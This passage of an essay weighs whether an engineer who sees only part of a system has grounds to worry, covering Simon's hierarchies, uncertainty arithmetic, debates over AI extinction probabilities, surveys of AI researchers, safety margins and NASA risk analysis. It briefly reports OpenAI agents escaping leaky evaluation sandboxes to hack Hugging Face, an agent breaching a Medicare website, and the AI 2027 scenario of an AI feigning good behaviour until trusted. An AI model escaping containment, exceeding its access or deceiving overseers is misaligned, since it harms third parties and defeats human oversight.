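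Simon explains why hierarchies are common with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units, so an interruption costs him only the unit he is working on. If Tempus has a 1 percent chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part, he finishes only about 44 watches in a million attempts. Simon estimates that Tempus needs some 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. An exact count of the lost work gives a figure nearer 2,000, but Tempus goes out of business either way. Simon concludes that hierarchies are the complex forms that have time to evolve.

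In a hierarchy, parts usually interact more strongly within a subsystem than across its boundary. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable when the links between subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building perfectly insulated from the outside, with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Suppose we make a square table of the rates at which heat flows from each cubicle to each other cubicle, per degree of temperature difference. If we group the cubicles by room, the large numbers fall into blocks along the diagonal, and all the numbers outside the blocks are small.

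Suppose a temperature difference between cubicles in the same room halves every 15 minutes, while a difference between rooms halves every day. After three hours, a 20-degree difference between two cubicles has shrunk to about 0.005 degrees, but a 10-degree difference between two rooms is still about 9.2 degrees. After a week, the rooms also differ by less than 0.1 degrees.

A person in one room can therefore ignore the other rooms for an afternoon. Over a week, she needs only one thermometer reading from each room, not one from each cubicle. Simon states the general result that each subsystem of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run.

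Simon's result is the best theoretical support for the claim that a partial view is usually enough. What a system will become depends on its long-run behaviour, when weak links count, but on Simon's account an engineer still needs only a summary of each neighbouring part. However, the result applies to systems that behave like the heat in his building, where a small flow has a small effect. Tightly coupled systems can behave more like a fire in one cubicle, when people next door need to know more than the average temperature of the room.

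Simon also says that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems, though common in nature. In one of his own examples, the price of most goods depends mainly on a few other goods and some broad averages, but consumers are an exception because they are strongly linked to most industries at once. A login service or a shared database can be similarly linked to most parts of a software system. *Complex systems* (2011), a post on the Understanding Society blog, casts doubt on whether social systems are hierarchies in Simon's sense. A business lobby, for example, may influence both a government's policy and a healthcare company's strategy without belonging to either.

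The evidence that hierarchies are common may also be biased. Simon suggests that we might largely fail to observe or understand complex systems without a hierarchy, because following all their interactions would exceed our memory and powers of calculation. If so, hierarchies seem common partly because they are the systems we can study. Near-decomposability should reassure an engineer only if she has some evidence that the links between her part and the rest of the system are weak.

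### Ignorance points in no direction

An engineer may have missed something important that makes the system safer. In one case from the STELLA workshop, a team's website survived because automatic updating had failed on a few servers without the team's knowledge. A sceptic can say that ignorance should make the engineer less sure of her estimate, but not more pessimistic.

A structure that can hold 120 units shows when this is right. An engineer expects a load of 100, and the standard deviation of her estimate, a measure of how far the true load is likely to fall from the expected one, is 5. Suppose her uncertainty follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If *μ* is the expected load and *σ* the standard deviation, the chance of an overload is

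1 − Φ((120 − *μ*)/*σ*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. With these numbers the limit is four standard deviations above the expected load, and the chance of exceeding it is about 0.003 percent. Now she realises how little she knows about the rest of the project and raises the standard deviation to 20. The limit is then only one standard deviation away.

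| Expected load | Chance of overload, standard deviation 5 | Chance of overload, standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003% | 16% |
| 120 | 50% | 50% |
| 130 | 98% | 69% |

Her best estimate is still 100, but an overload is now about 5,000 times as likely. If she had expected a load of 130, the same loss of confidence would have lowered the chance of an overload from about 98 to 69 percent, because the load could more easily have been well below her estimate. If she had expected exactly 120, the limit, the chance would not have changed. Greater uncertainty raises the chance of crossing a threshold only when the best estimate is on the safe side of it.

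This answers the sceptic in most engineering cases. Engineers rarely approve a structure that they expect to fail, so learning that they know less than they thought should usually make them more worried. By the same reasoning, someone who was sure the structure would fail should become less sure.

The size of the damage can matter as well as the chance of it. If the expected load is 130 and the limit is 120, the average overload rises from 10 units to 14 when the standard deviation goes from 5 to 20, counting loads below the limit as zero overload. If damage grows in proportion to the overload, the pessimist should expect more damage with the larger standard deviation, even though he is less sure that there will be any. If the structure collapses at 120 and extra weight does no further damage, only the chance of collapse matters.

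The sceptic can still reply, with good reason, that a partial view alone does not justify using a standard deviation of 20 instead of 5. Suppose the engineer had estimated the loads on 50 similar structures, also from a partial view, and nearly all her estimates were within 10 units of the true load. That accuracy is evidence for the smaller figure. Using the larger one is also expensive, because she would need a structure that could hold 180 units to bring the chance of overload back to 0.003 percent.

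### Worry without a usable probability

An engineer who says only that something might go wrong gives a manager little help in deciding how much to spend on preventing it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) made a version of this objection about existential risk from AI, here meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works in this case.

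One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but there are none for extinction caused by AI. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgement. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts gave a median chance of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38 percent. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

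A good record on ordinary questions does not show which forecaster to trust about rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1 percent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

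More recent estimates vary just as widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, ranging from AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20 percent to safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent. Hinton said anybody who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside an AI company can use a figure of 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

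In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, objected to the 2024 essay and argued that probabilities for unique or rare events are useful and can help policymakers. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's summary, Hickman's reasons include that probabilities let people check who has predicted AI progress accurately and that they can be used alongside scenario planning. The first reason is stronger for events that will happen soon and often. A record of predicting test scores is little evidence that someone's estimate of extinction risk is accurate, as Narayanan and Kapoor's two forecasters show. But the lack of a proven record counts against low estimates as well as high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, though they think nobody can estimate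 that risk well.

They deliberately do not examine reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to prove their case. Grant and Quiggin's cautious regulator instead puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to build. Much of this dispute is about who should have to provide evidence when there is little of it, and a better forecast would not settle that.

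A decision-maker can also manage without an exact probability. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accepts that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic AI risk. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends that analysts use other tools for handling uncertainty in addition to asking experts for probabilities. A simple approach is to work out how likely a failure would have to be for an action to be worth its cost. A $20,000 test that would prevent a $50 million failure is worth running if the chance of that failure is above 20,000/50,000,000, or 1 in 2,500. An engineer who can say only that the chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50 knows enough to run it. If her range is from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, she doesn't know enough and should look for a cheaper test or better evidence.

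People who disagree about AI's future sometimes agree on what to do about it. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Both think either probability is high enough that society needs a serious plan. People find it harder to agree on expensive measures, such as halting AI development, because the probability needed to justify them may lie between their estimates.

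### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in a sense that includes electricity and the internet, so they do not treat it as a minor matter. They contrast their view with the idea of AI as something like a separate species. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

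Their view depends on comparisons with the past. According to the description of *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an Ezra Klein Show interview with Narayanan, he argues that AI is close enough to earlier revolutionary technologies to give us a road map. This is compatible with the claim that nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI, because people have adopted many powerful technologies and none has caused human extinction. But the history of electricity is a guide to AI only as long as AI resembles electricity in the ways that matter. Narayanan accepts a limit of this kind in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a talk he gave in July. He says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that greatly speed up the development of their successors. He takes that possibility seriously but says he isn't losing sleep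 over it.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject of safety in September, after OpenAI's agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they sought a middle ground between the views of cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that they expected AI to keep improving quickly. They want many kinds of defence against its risks and think resilience, which they consider the most neglected, should become central.

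Resilience is useful when nobody knows which failure to expect. A hospital that can keep treating patients on paper is better off whether a bug, an attack or an unforeseen interaction brings down its computers, and its managers don't need to know how likely each one is. Hayek admired something similar in markets, where another supplier steps in no matter why the first one failed. Resilience works when people have the time and means to recover, so it helps least when an engineer worries that the first serious failure will be irreversible.

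## The case that such concern is ordinary caution, not a fringe belief

People who defend concern about AI argue that engineers in older fields learn to worry in much the same way, and that professional codes sometimes require them to act on their worries. They are responding to critics who often compare people who worry about AI to a religious sect. If that comparison is fair, an engineer's concern about a system she sees only in part may come more from her social circle than from the system.

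### The comparison with a cult

In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, summed up as a plea to stop "freaking out" about AI. Andreessen (2023) wrote that the AI risk movement "has all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". Millenarian groups expect a sudden transformation of society. They believe that only drastic events can change society, and that a devoted few will bring about the transformation or survive it. Andreessen matched each of these elements to the AI risk movement. For example, the arrival of AI is the transformation, and bans or air strikes on data centres are the drastic events. He also called the worriers unscientific because they mostly did not explain what would prove them wrong.

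A true warning can fit the same pattern. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth, a small group of specialists would predict the end of the world and demand extreme measures. We would have to check their measurements to find out whether they were right. Alan Jacobs, who wrote critical notes in the margins of Andreessen's essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he still objected that calling people cultists does not settle whether it will.

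In June 2023, Bryan Cantrill, a co-founder of the computer maker Oxide, discussed topics from the Californian cult Heaven's Gate to memory sockets in the podcast *Okay, Doomer* (Cantrill and Leventhal, 2023). In a talk later that year, *Intelligence is not Enough* (Cantrill, 2023), he called the fear of extinction by a computer program "so absurd that at some level, it does not merit serious consideration".

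He supported this with stories about building a new computer. Its processor kept restarting after 1.25 seconds, although the manufacturer's test tool showed that the power supply was excellent. After weeks of work, Oxide's engineers found that the voltage regulator was setting the right voltage but never sending the message to confirm it. In another case, a network card worked reliably only if it was reset twice. Nobody had noticed this on other computers for years because their start-up software happened to include a second reset, probably for some device from the 1980s or 1990s. Oxide had written its own start-up software, which reset the card only once.

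Cantrill concluded that engineering takes teamwork, curiosity and resilience as well as intelligence, so a program could not design weapons by itself. His broader claim that AI cannot do engineering work on its own is now out of date, at least for software. But his stories also give engineers reason to worry, because both faults came from how parts affected one another, and the official tools and documents did not reveal them. Cantrill accepts that some fears of technology are justified, and he wants governments to enforce and extend the safety rules they already have.

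The comparison returned in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing the industry of "gambling with our lives" (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). In November Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI, described the circle around Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a messianic cult, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026, *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人*). A year earlier, Salvaggio had likened going to a conference on advanced AI to "attending a church service for someone else's faith" (2025, *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*). He called the people he met there well-meaning experts, not frauds, but found their evidence flimsy and thought their vocabulary made it hard for doubters to speak up.

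### Who gains from alarming claims

Another explanation for the alarm is money. Andreessen borrowed an economists' story about the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers supported it because they got rich selling alcohol illegally. He compared AI executives to the bootleggers, since strict rules could protect them from new competitors. In *The Other AIs*, Houser (2026) writes that AI companies would not be "the first cult leaders to profit from predictions of apocalypse". She also argues that talk of what AI may decide to do distracts from what its makers are choosing to do now. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) similarly argues that a machine powerful enough to destroy everyone also sounds worth an enormous investment.

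LeCun points to an earlier alarm, in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in case people used it to mass-produce false news. Amodei was then a research executive there. Cornell researchers later had people rate the credibility of the model's texts on a ten-point scale. A version half the size scored 6.72 and the full version 6.91, according to 观察者网. Holding back the full version therefore seems to have achieved little. But the scores do not show that either version was harmless, and a company that releases a model in stages can learn from the early releases.

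In October, the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI disaster scenario *AI 2027*, replied to the charge of self-interest in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He points out that many worried experts have no AI company to promote, and that others gave up a great deal of money to speak. Coxon probably lost millions of dollars in shares. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligent AI in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in technology. Alexander also thinks frightening the public would be a foolish way to sell a product. LeCun agrees, and called executives' talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

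This is good evidence that the fear did not begin as a sales pitch. It is weaker evidence about why companies repeat it now, because investors may favour sincere people whose beliefs suit them. Houser makes roughly this point about the industry, while accepting that it employs plenty of true believers. The other side has financial interests too. LeCun runs an AI company, and Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have promoted many of the attacks on people who warn about AI. Since both sides have something to gain, readers cannot settle the matter by looking at motives.

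The science writer Philip Ball makes a better objection in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he writes that journalists tend to assume the people who build AI must know best about its dangers. Engineers' partial view gives some reason to doubt this. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. That work would have taught him much about how models gain abilities, but less about how governments or armies would respond to a dangerous model.

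### Safety factors and defence in depth

Engineers have long allowed for loads that nobody can specify. A safety factor is the strength of a structure divided by the load its designer expects. Washington Roebling designed the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge to be about six times as strong as they needed to be. In 1878 he discovered that a contractor had been cheating him by supplying bad wire, much of which was already in the cables and could not be removed. According to David McCullough's *The Great Bridge* (1972), Roebling had not predicted the fraud, but he calculated that his safety margin still left the cables strong enough. He also had about 150 good wires added to each cable.

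Even a modest margin can make an overload much less likely. For the structure described earlier, with an expected load of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, raising the safety factor from 1.2 to 1.5 cuts the chance of an overload from 16 percent to about 0.6 percent. An engineer who follows this practice chooses a larger factor when she knows less about the load. She also avoids using up the margin later just because nothing has gone wrong so far, a misuse of the "safety factor" that the physicist Richard Feynman found at NASA.

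But a safety factor covers only the quantity the engineer has measured, so it protects well against a bigger load of a familiar kind and poorly against an interaction nobody thought of. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, could withstand the steady push of a much stronger wind than the one that destroyed it in 1940. It collapsed because the wind and the deck's twisting reinforced each other, which its designers had not considered.

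Defence in depth helps with some of those. Designers place several barriers between a hazard and the public, so that no single mistake can cause a disaster. In a nuclear reactor, the fuel sits in metal tubes inside a steel vessel, which stands in a strong containment building. The accident at Three Mile Island unfolded in a way the designers had not foreseen. The fuel melted and water escaped from the cooling system, but the containment building kept in nearly all the dangerous material.

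Under this approach, an engineer assumes that her own barrier will fail one day and considers what else might fail with it. If three barriers each fail independently in one emergency out of 100, all three fail together in one out of a million. But if a power cut disables all three in one emergency out of 1,000, the chance of losing them all rises to about 1 in 1,000. Extra barriers also add the complexity that Perrow warned about, so a fourth is not always an improvement.

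LeCun's account of a recent AI incident fits the view that such concern is ordinary caution. He told Forlini that OpenAI's agents were able to hack Hugging Face because the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". An engineer who had worried beforehand that the sandboxes might leak, and asked for a second barrier, would have been right, although LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and offered his account as a reason not to fear AI.

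### Duties to speak up

The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. Engineers whose judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, obliges members to report signs of risks that might cause harm. Under that code, they may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing.

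Under the ACM code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them often as the system changes in use, or not deploy it. They should also take extraordinary care with machine learning, the technique behind today's AI.

Both codes set conditions on raising concerns. The NSPE lets engineers express technical opinions in public if they know the facts and are competent in the subject. The ACM warns that careless reports of risk can do harm, and tells members to assess the situation first. An engineer who sees only part of a system can easily meet these conditions when she reports that nobody has tested a connection between her part and another, but would find it much harder if she announced that the whole system was going to fail. Although the codes cannot establish whether a particular warning is correct, they show that both professions regard giving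 one as normal conduct.

### Chronic unease

Safety researchers also treat some kinds of worry as a skill. The psychologist James Reason wrote in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) that "chronic unease is the price of safety". When a plant runs for years without an accident, he argued, people gradually come to think the danger has gone and stop maintaining the defences that kept it away.

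In *Chronic unease for safety in managers*, Fruhen, Flin and McLeod (2014) identify five components of chronic unease: vigilance, a tendency to worry, pessimism, flexible thinking, and "requisite imagination", the ability to picture how things might go wrong. An uneasy manager who hears that a valve has passed every inspection might ask who inspected it and what they could have missed. Flexible thinking matters because it lets her accept a good answer. A manager with only the other four traits could easily be someone no evidence would reassure.

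Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, saw similar habits in the 1980s, when they studied organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents. In air traffic control, colleagues would gather around a controller whose airspace was getting busy and watch for trouble. On the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Officers sent the airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched for it, and the next day they praised the seaman at a ceremony. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later called this attitude "preoccupation with failure" in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). This means treating a small error as a possible symptom of something larger, and reporting one's own mistakes.

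These studies show that people who do dangerous jobs well respect this kind of worry. They are weaker evidence that worry makes the jobs safer, because the researchers chose organisations that already had good records. Carriers and control centres also repeat the same operations thousands of times, so their staff soon learn which worries deserve attention. An engineer working on a new kind of system gets much less of this feedback.

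Worry can also harm the people who feel it. Staff at several AI companies and at the UK's AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm, according to a *Financial Times* report that Forlini describes. LeCun says that such people suffer from "paranoia" and make poor decisions as a result. On the carrier, the seaman's worry led to a search, which ended when someone found the tool. Engineers who never check whether their worries are justified have no similar way to end them.

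### How many AI researchers are worried

Surveys can test whether a view is fringe in the sense that hardly anyone in the field holds it. The best-known series is by the research group AI Impacts, whose *FAQ* lists surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

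In the 2023 survey, between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, according to IFLScience. Asked more generally how good or bad advanced AI would be for people, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" result, such as extinction. Alexander reports that in the 2024 survey of 1,580 respondents, more than half put extinction or severe disempowerment at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent wanted the field to give more priority to safety research. One version of the 2023 question had already produced a majority, so the 2024 result does not necessarily mean that researchers had become more worried.

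Only 15 percent of the people invited to the 2023 survey replied. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who did not worry about AI were less likely to open the survey. If between 38 and 51 percent of the respondents saw a risk of about 10 percent or more, and nobody who ignored the survey did, the share would be between 6 and 8 percent of everyone invited. In a field with many thousands of researchers, that is still a lot of people. The survey's organisers took steps to reduce this bias, so the true share is probably higher. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected that the framing of the questions could itself promote the idea of an apocalypse.

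Before a Harvard event, audience members put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average, in reply to a question adapted from the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between their average and the survey's partly to who chose to come, and partly to changes in the question and the rapid progress of AI since 2023.

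Other surveys find less worry, or worry about different things. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of these, 47 percent were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 15 percent were more concerned than excited. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three areas of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 percent, compared with about 12.5 percent for each area if they had chosen at random. The experts shared some priorities, but no area was a top-three choice for most of them.

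These results are compatible because the same researcher can count as unworried in one survey and worried in another. She can be excited about AI in daily life, think that cyberattacks are the most pressing problem of the next five years, and still see a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe later.

More recent evidence points to widespread concern. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*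 reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

A letter shows how many people agree with it but not how many disagree, and "many staff" could mean dozens or thousands. People may also sign for different reasons. Someone who sees a 1 percent chance of disaster could support the July letter as readily as someone who sees a 50 percent chance. Insiders' public statements also vary. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Aidan Clark, a research executive at OpenAI, wrote only that he had begun to ask himself whether "things are moving too fast"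 and was "honestly not sure", in a post quoted by Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

Given these numbers, concern about AI is not a fringe view among the people who study and build it, but it could still be unjustified. GM's engineers agreed that a stalling car was not a safety problem, and they were wrong. AI researchers also read the same papers and talk to one another, so a thousand similar answers may reflect far fewer than a thousand independent judgements. And if each researcher sees only part of the system, adding up their answers does not produce a view of the whole.

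### Telling caution from dogma

A cautious engineer can usually explain how the harm would come about. For example, she might say that the airbags turn off when the key slips to Accessory, which a colleague can check. Requiring such an explanation for every worry would be too strict, because nobody can describe an interaction she has not thought of. But she can still identify where a surprise might come from, such as two systems that nobody has run together, and point to similar projects where surprises occurred.

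Her response should also be proportionate to the danger and to the strength of her evidence. The most sensible first steps are usually small and easy to undo, such as asking a question, running a test or delaying a release by a week. She cannot tell which response is right from the strength of her fear. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes two opposite plans for people who work at AI companies and share the fear that AI could be catastrophic. One is to resign at once and warn the public. The other is for the more careful companies to build powerful AI before their rivals do and use the lead to work on safety.

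Finally, she should be able to name evidence that would change her mind, as Andreessen demanded. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her system contains a dangerous hidden fault, and a new test would find such a fault 80 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the system passes, the chance that it still contains the fault is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.02,

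or about 2 percent. If she still believes 10 percent after the pass, she must think that the test could not have found the fault, and she should have said so before anyone ran it.

Some fears about AI are hard to test in this way. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) recounts the scenario in *AI 2027*, where a superintelligent AI behaves well until people think they have solved how to control it, and then kills them. In that story, good behaviour is no evidence of safety. Someone who believes it has to look for other evidence, such as how models work internally or whether weaker models ever try to deceive their makers. The scenario's dates can be checked against events. At publication, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

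Buterin labels his own essay "medium confidence" and thinks anyone more confident than that about the future of AI is "totally crazy". That also applies to critics such as LeCun, who reports "zero concerns". It is reasonable to ask him what an AI system would have to do to concern him.

### From tests and margins to extinction

Critics can accept everything that engineers say about safety factors and unease, and reply that it supports only tests and margins. An engineer who doubles the strength of a beam is not predicting that the building will fall. The psychologist Steven Pinker separates AI safety from AI doom in this way in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that the dangers of AI are real but that, in the letter's introductory words, "doomerism may be counterproductive". Zack Korman goes further in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026), using an OpenAI agent's breach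 of a Medicare website to argue that the real danger is mundane and that the companies' fixation on a future "machine god" makes it worse.

The critics are right that a partial view of a system is not enough to forecast extinction. Someone who makes that forecast must also believe roughly four things: that AI will become far more capable than people, that it will act against their interests, that they will fail to stop it, and that the harm will be total. If each of these has a 50 percent chance, given that the earlier ones are true, the risk of extinction is about 6 percent. At 80 percent each it is 41 percent, and at 20 percent each it is 0.16 percent, so modest disagreements at each step produce large differences in the result. An engineer who works on one part of an AI system might learn something about the first two, but she learns little about the others.

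Ordinary caution also covers severe harms. Engineers use larger safety factors for lift cables than for bookshelves, because a broken cable can kill people. They build a pilot plant before a full-sized one, so that the first surprises are small. If somebody makes a reasonable case that a system could do irreversible harm on a huge scale, the same caution justifies more tests and a slower increase in size, even when the probability is low or unclear. Engineers can't work out from these habits how much more caution is needed, and an AI system has no agreed quantity that they could double like the thickness of a beam.

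An engineer can also act on much of this without a view about extinction. Alexander puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 25 to 30 percent, and Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points". But according to Robbins's satirical account of their quarrel, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), both agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. The staff whom Axios described made a narrower judgement, that particular models were not ready for release. Engineers routinely make such judgements about bridges and aircraft, and their colleagues can check them against test results.

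## How much danger comes from what nobody foresaw: rockets and reactors

An engineer can rely on a project's risk analysis if the hazards missing from it add only a few percent to the total danger. If they outweigh the listed hazards, she has good reason to worry even when the analysis looks reassuring. Rockets and nuclear reactors offer a way to find out which is the case, because analysts have published numerical estimates of their risks and decades of use have since shown how often they fail.

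A system's known risk is the part that its formal analysis covers. The rest is unknown or underappreciated risk, which includes hazards that nobody thought of and hazards that people knew about but rated too low. Training slides in NASA's *Understanding Risk* (2024) add the two to get the total risk. The main attempt to measure the unknown or underappreciated part is the NASA-funded paper *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014).

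### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers usually calculate known risk using probabilistic risk assessment. NASA (2016) describes this as answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what would happen as a result.

Suppose an analyst is studying fuel leaks on a rocket. She begins with the leak and draws an event tree, which branches wherever events could go either way. A valve may or may not shut off the fuel, and if it doesn't, the fuel may or may not catch fire. Each route through the tree is a scenario. To find out how often the valve fails, she draws a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to possible causes such as a jammed part or a loss of power, and she looks up how often each has happened in tests and earlier use. If one flight in 100 has a leak, the valve fails one time in 50, and escaping fuel catches fire one time in five, the chance of a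 fire is

1/100 × 1/50 × 1/5 = 1/25,000.

She does the same for every other scenario that ends in disaster and adds up the results. If she has 25 scenarios as likely as this one, the known risk is about 1 in 1,000 per flight.

Her multiplication assumes that a leak doesn't affect the valve. The National Academies point out that when failures depend on one another, one usually makes the next more likely. If the leaking fuel can freeze the valve, so that it fails in half of all leaks, the chance of a fire is 1 in 1,000 and the total risk nearly doubles. An analyst can include the freezing in the tree only if she knows about it. Otherwise she gets the lower figure, and nothing in her calculation shows that it is wrong. She also in effect assigns zero risk to any scenario she leaves out.

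Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014) write in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* that missing scenarios typically come from organisational problems, or from interactions that have little to do with how designers meant the parts to work together. One of their examples is the loss of the Space Shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. During launch, a piece of the foam that insulated the fuel tank broke off and made a hole in the front edge of a wing. Hot gas entered through the hole when the Shuttle returned to Earth. Tests of separate subsystems tend to miss interactions like this. Tests of the whole vehicle in flight conditions might find them, but they cost too much to repeat often.

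Nearly 200 engineers, astronauts, managers and others had contributed to the Shuttle's risk assessment by 2009. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at 1 in 85 per flight, with a range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. The range allows for uncertainty about the numbers in the model but not for scenarios missing from it. The analysts also left out spacewalks, hazards from cargo, and most work on the ground before launch. NASA had by then lost two Shuttles in 129 flights, or 1 in 65, which agrees well with the estimate. That agreement is weak evidence that the method can predict accidents, because the analysts knew about both losses and had built their causes into the model.

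### The Shuttle's risk in hindsight

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used a model that included the lessons of both accidents to recalculate the risk at important points in the Shuttle's history. The recalculated risk was 1 in 12 for the first flight, in 1981, and 1 in 90 for STS-133, one of the last, according to Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*. NASA's engineers and managers had thought the risk was far lower than 1 in 12 when the Shuttle began to fly.

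Some accounts give 1 in 9 for the first flight. That figure comes from a newspaper report on an internal NASA study, which *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) summarised in February 2011. The newspaper gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for the next 16. NASA had not yet released the full study, according to *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011). The better figure is 1 in 12, because Hamlin's paper, presented that September, gives it and Benjamin and his co-authors also use it. NASA does not seem to have explained the change.

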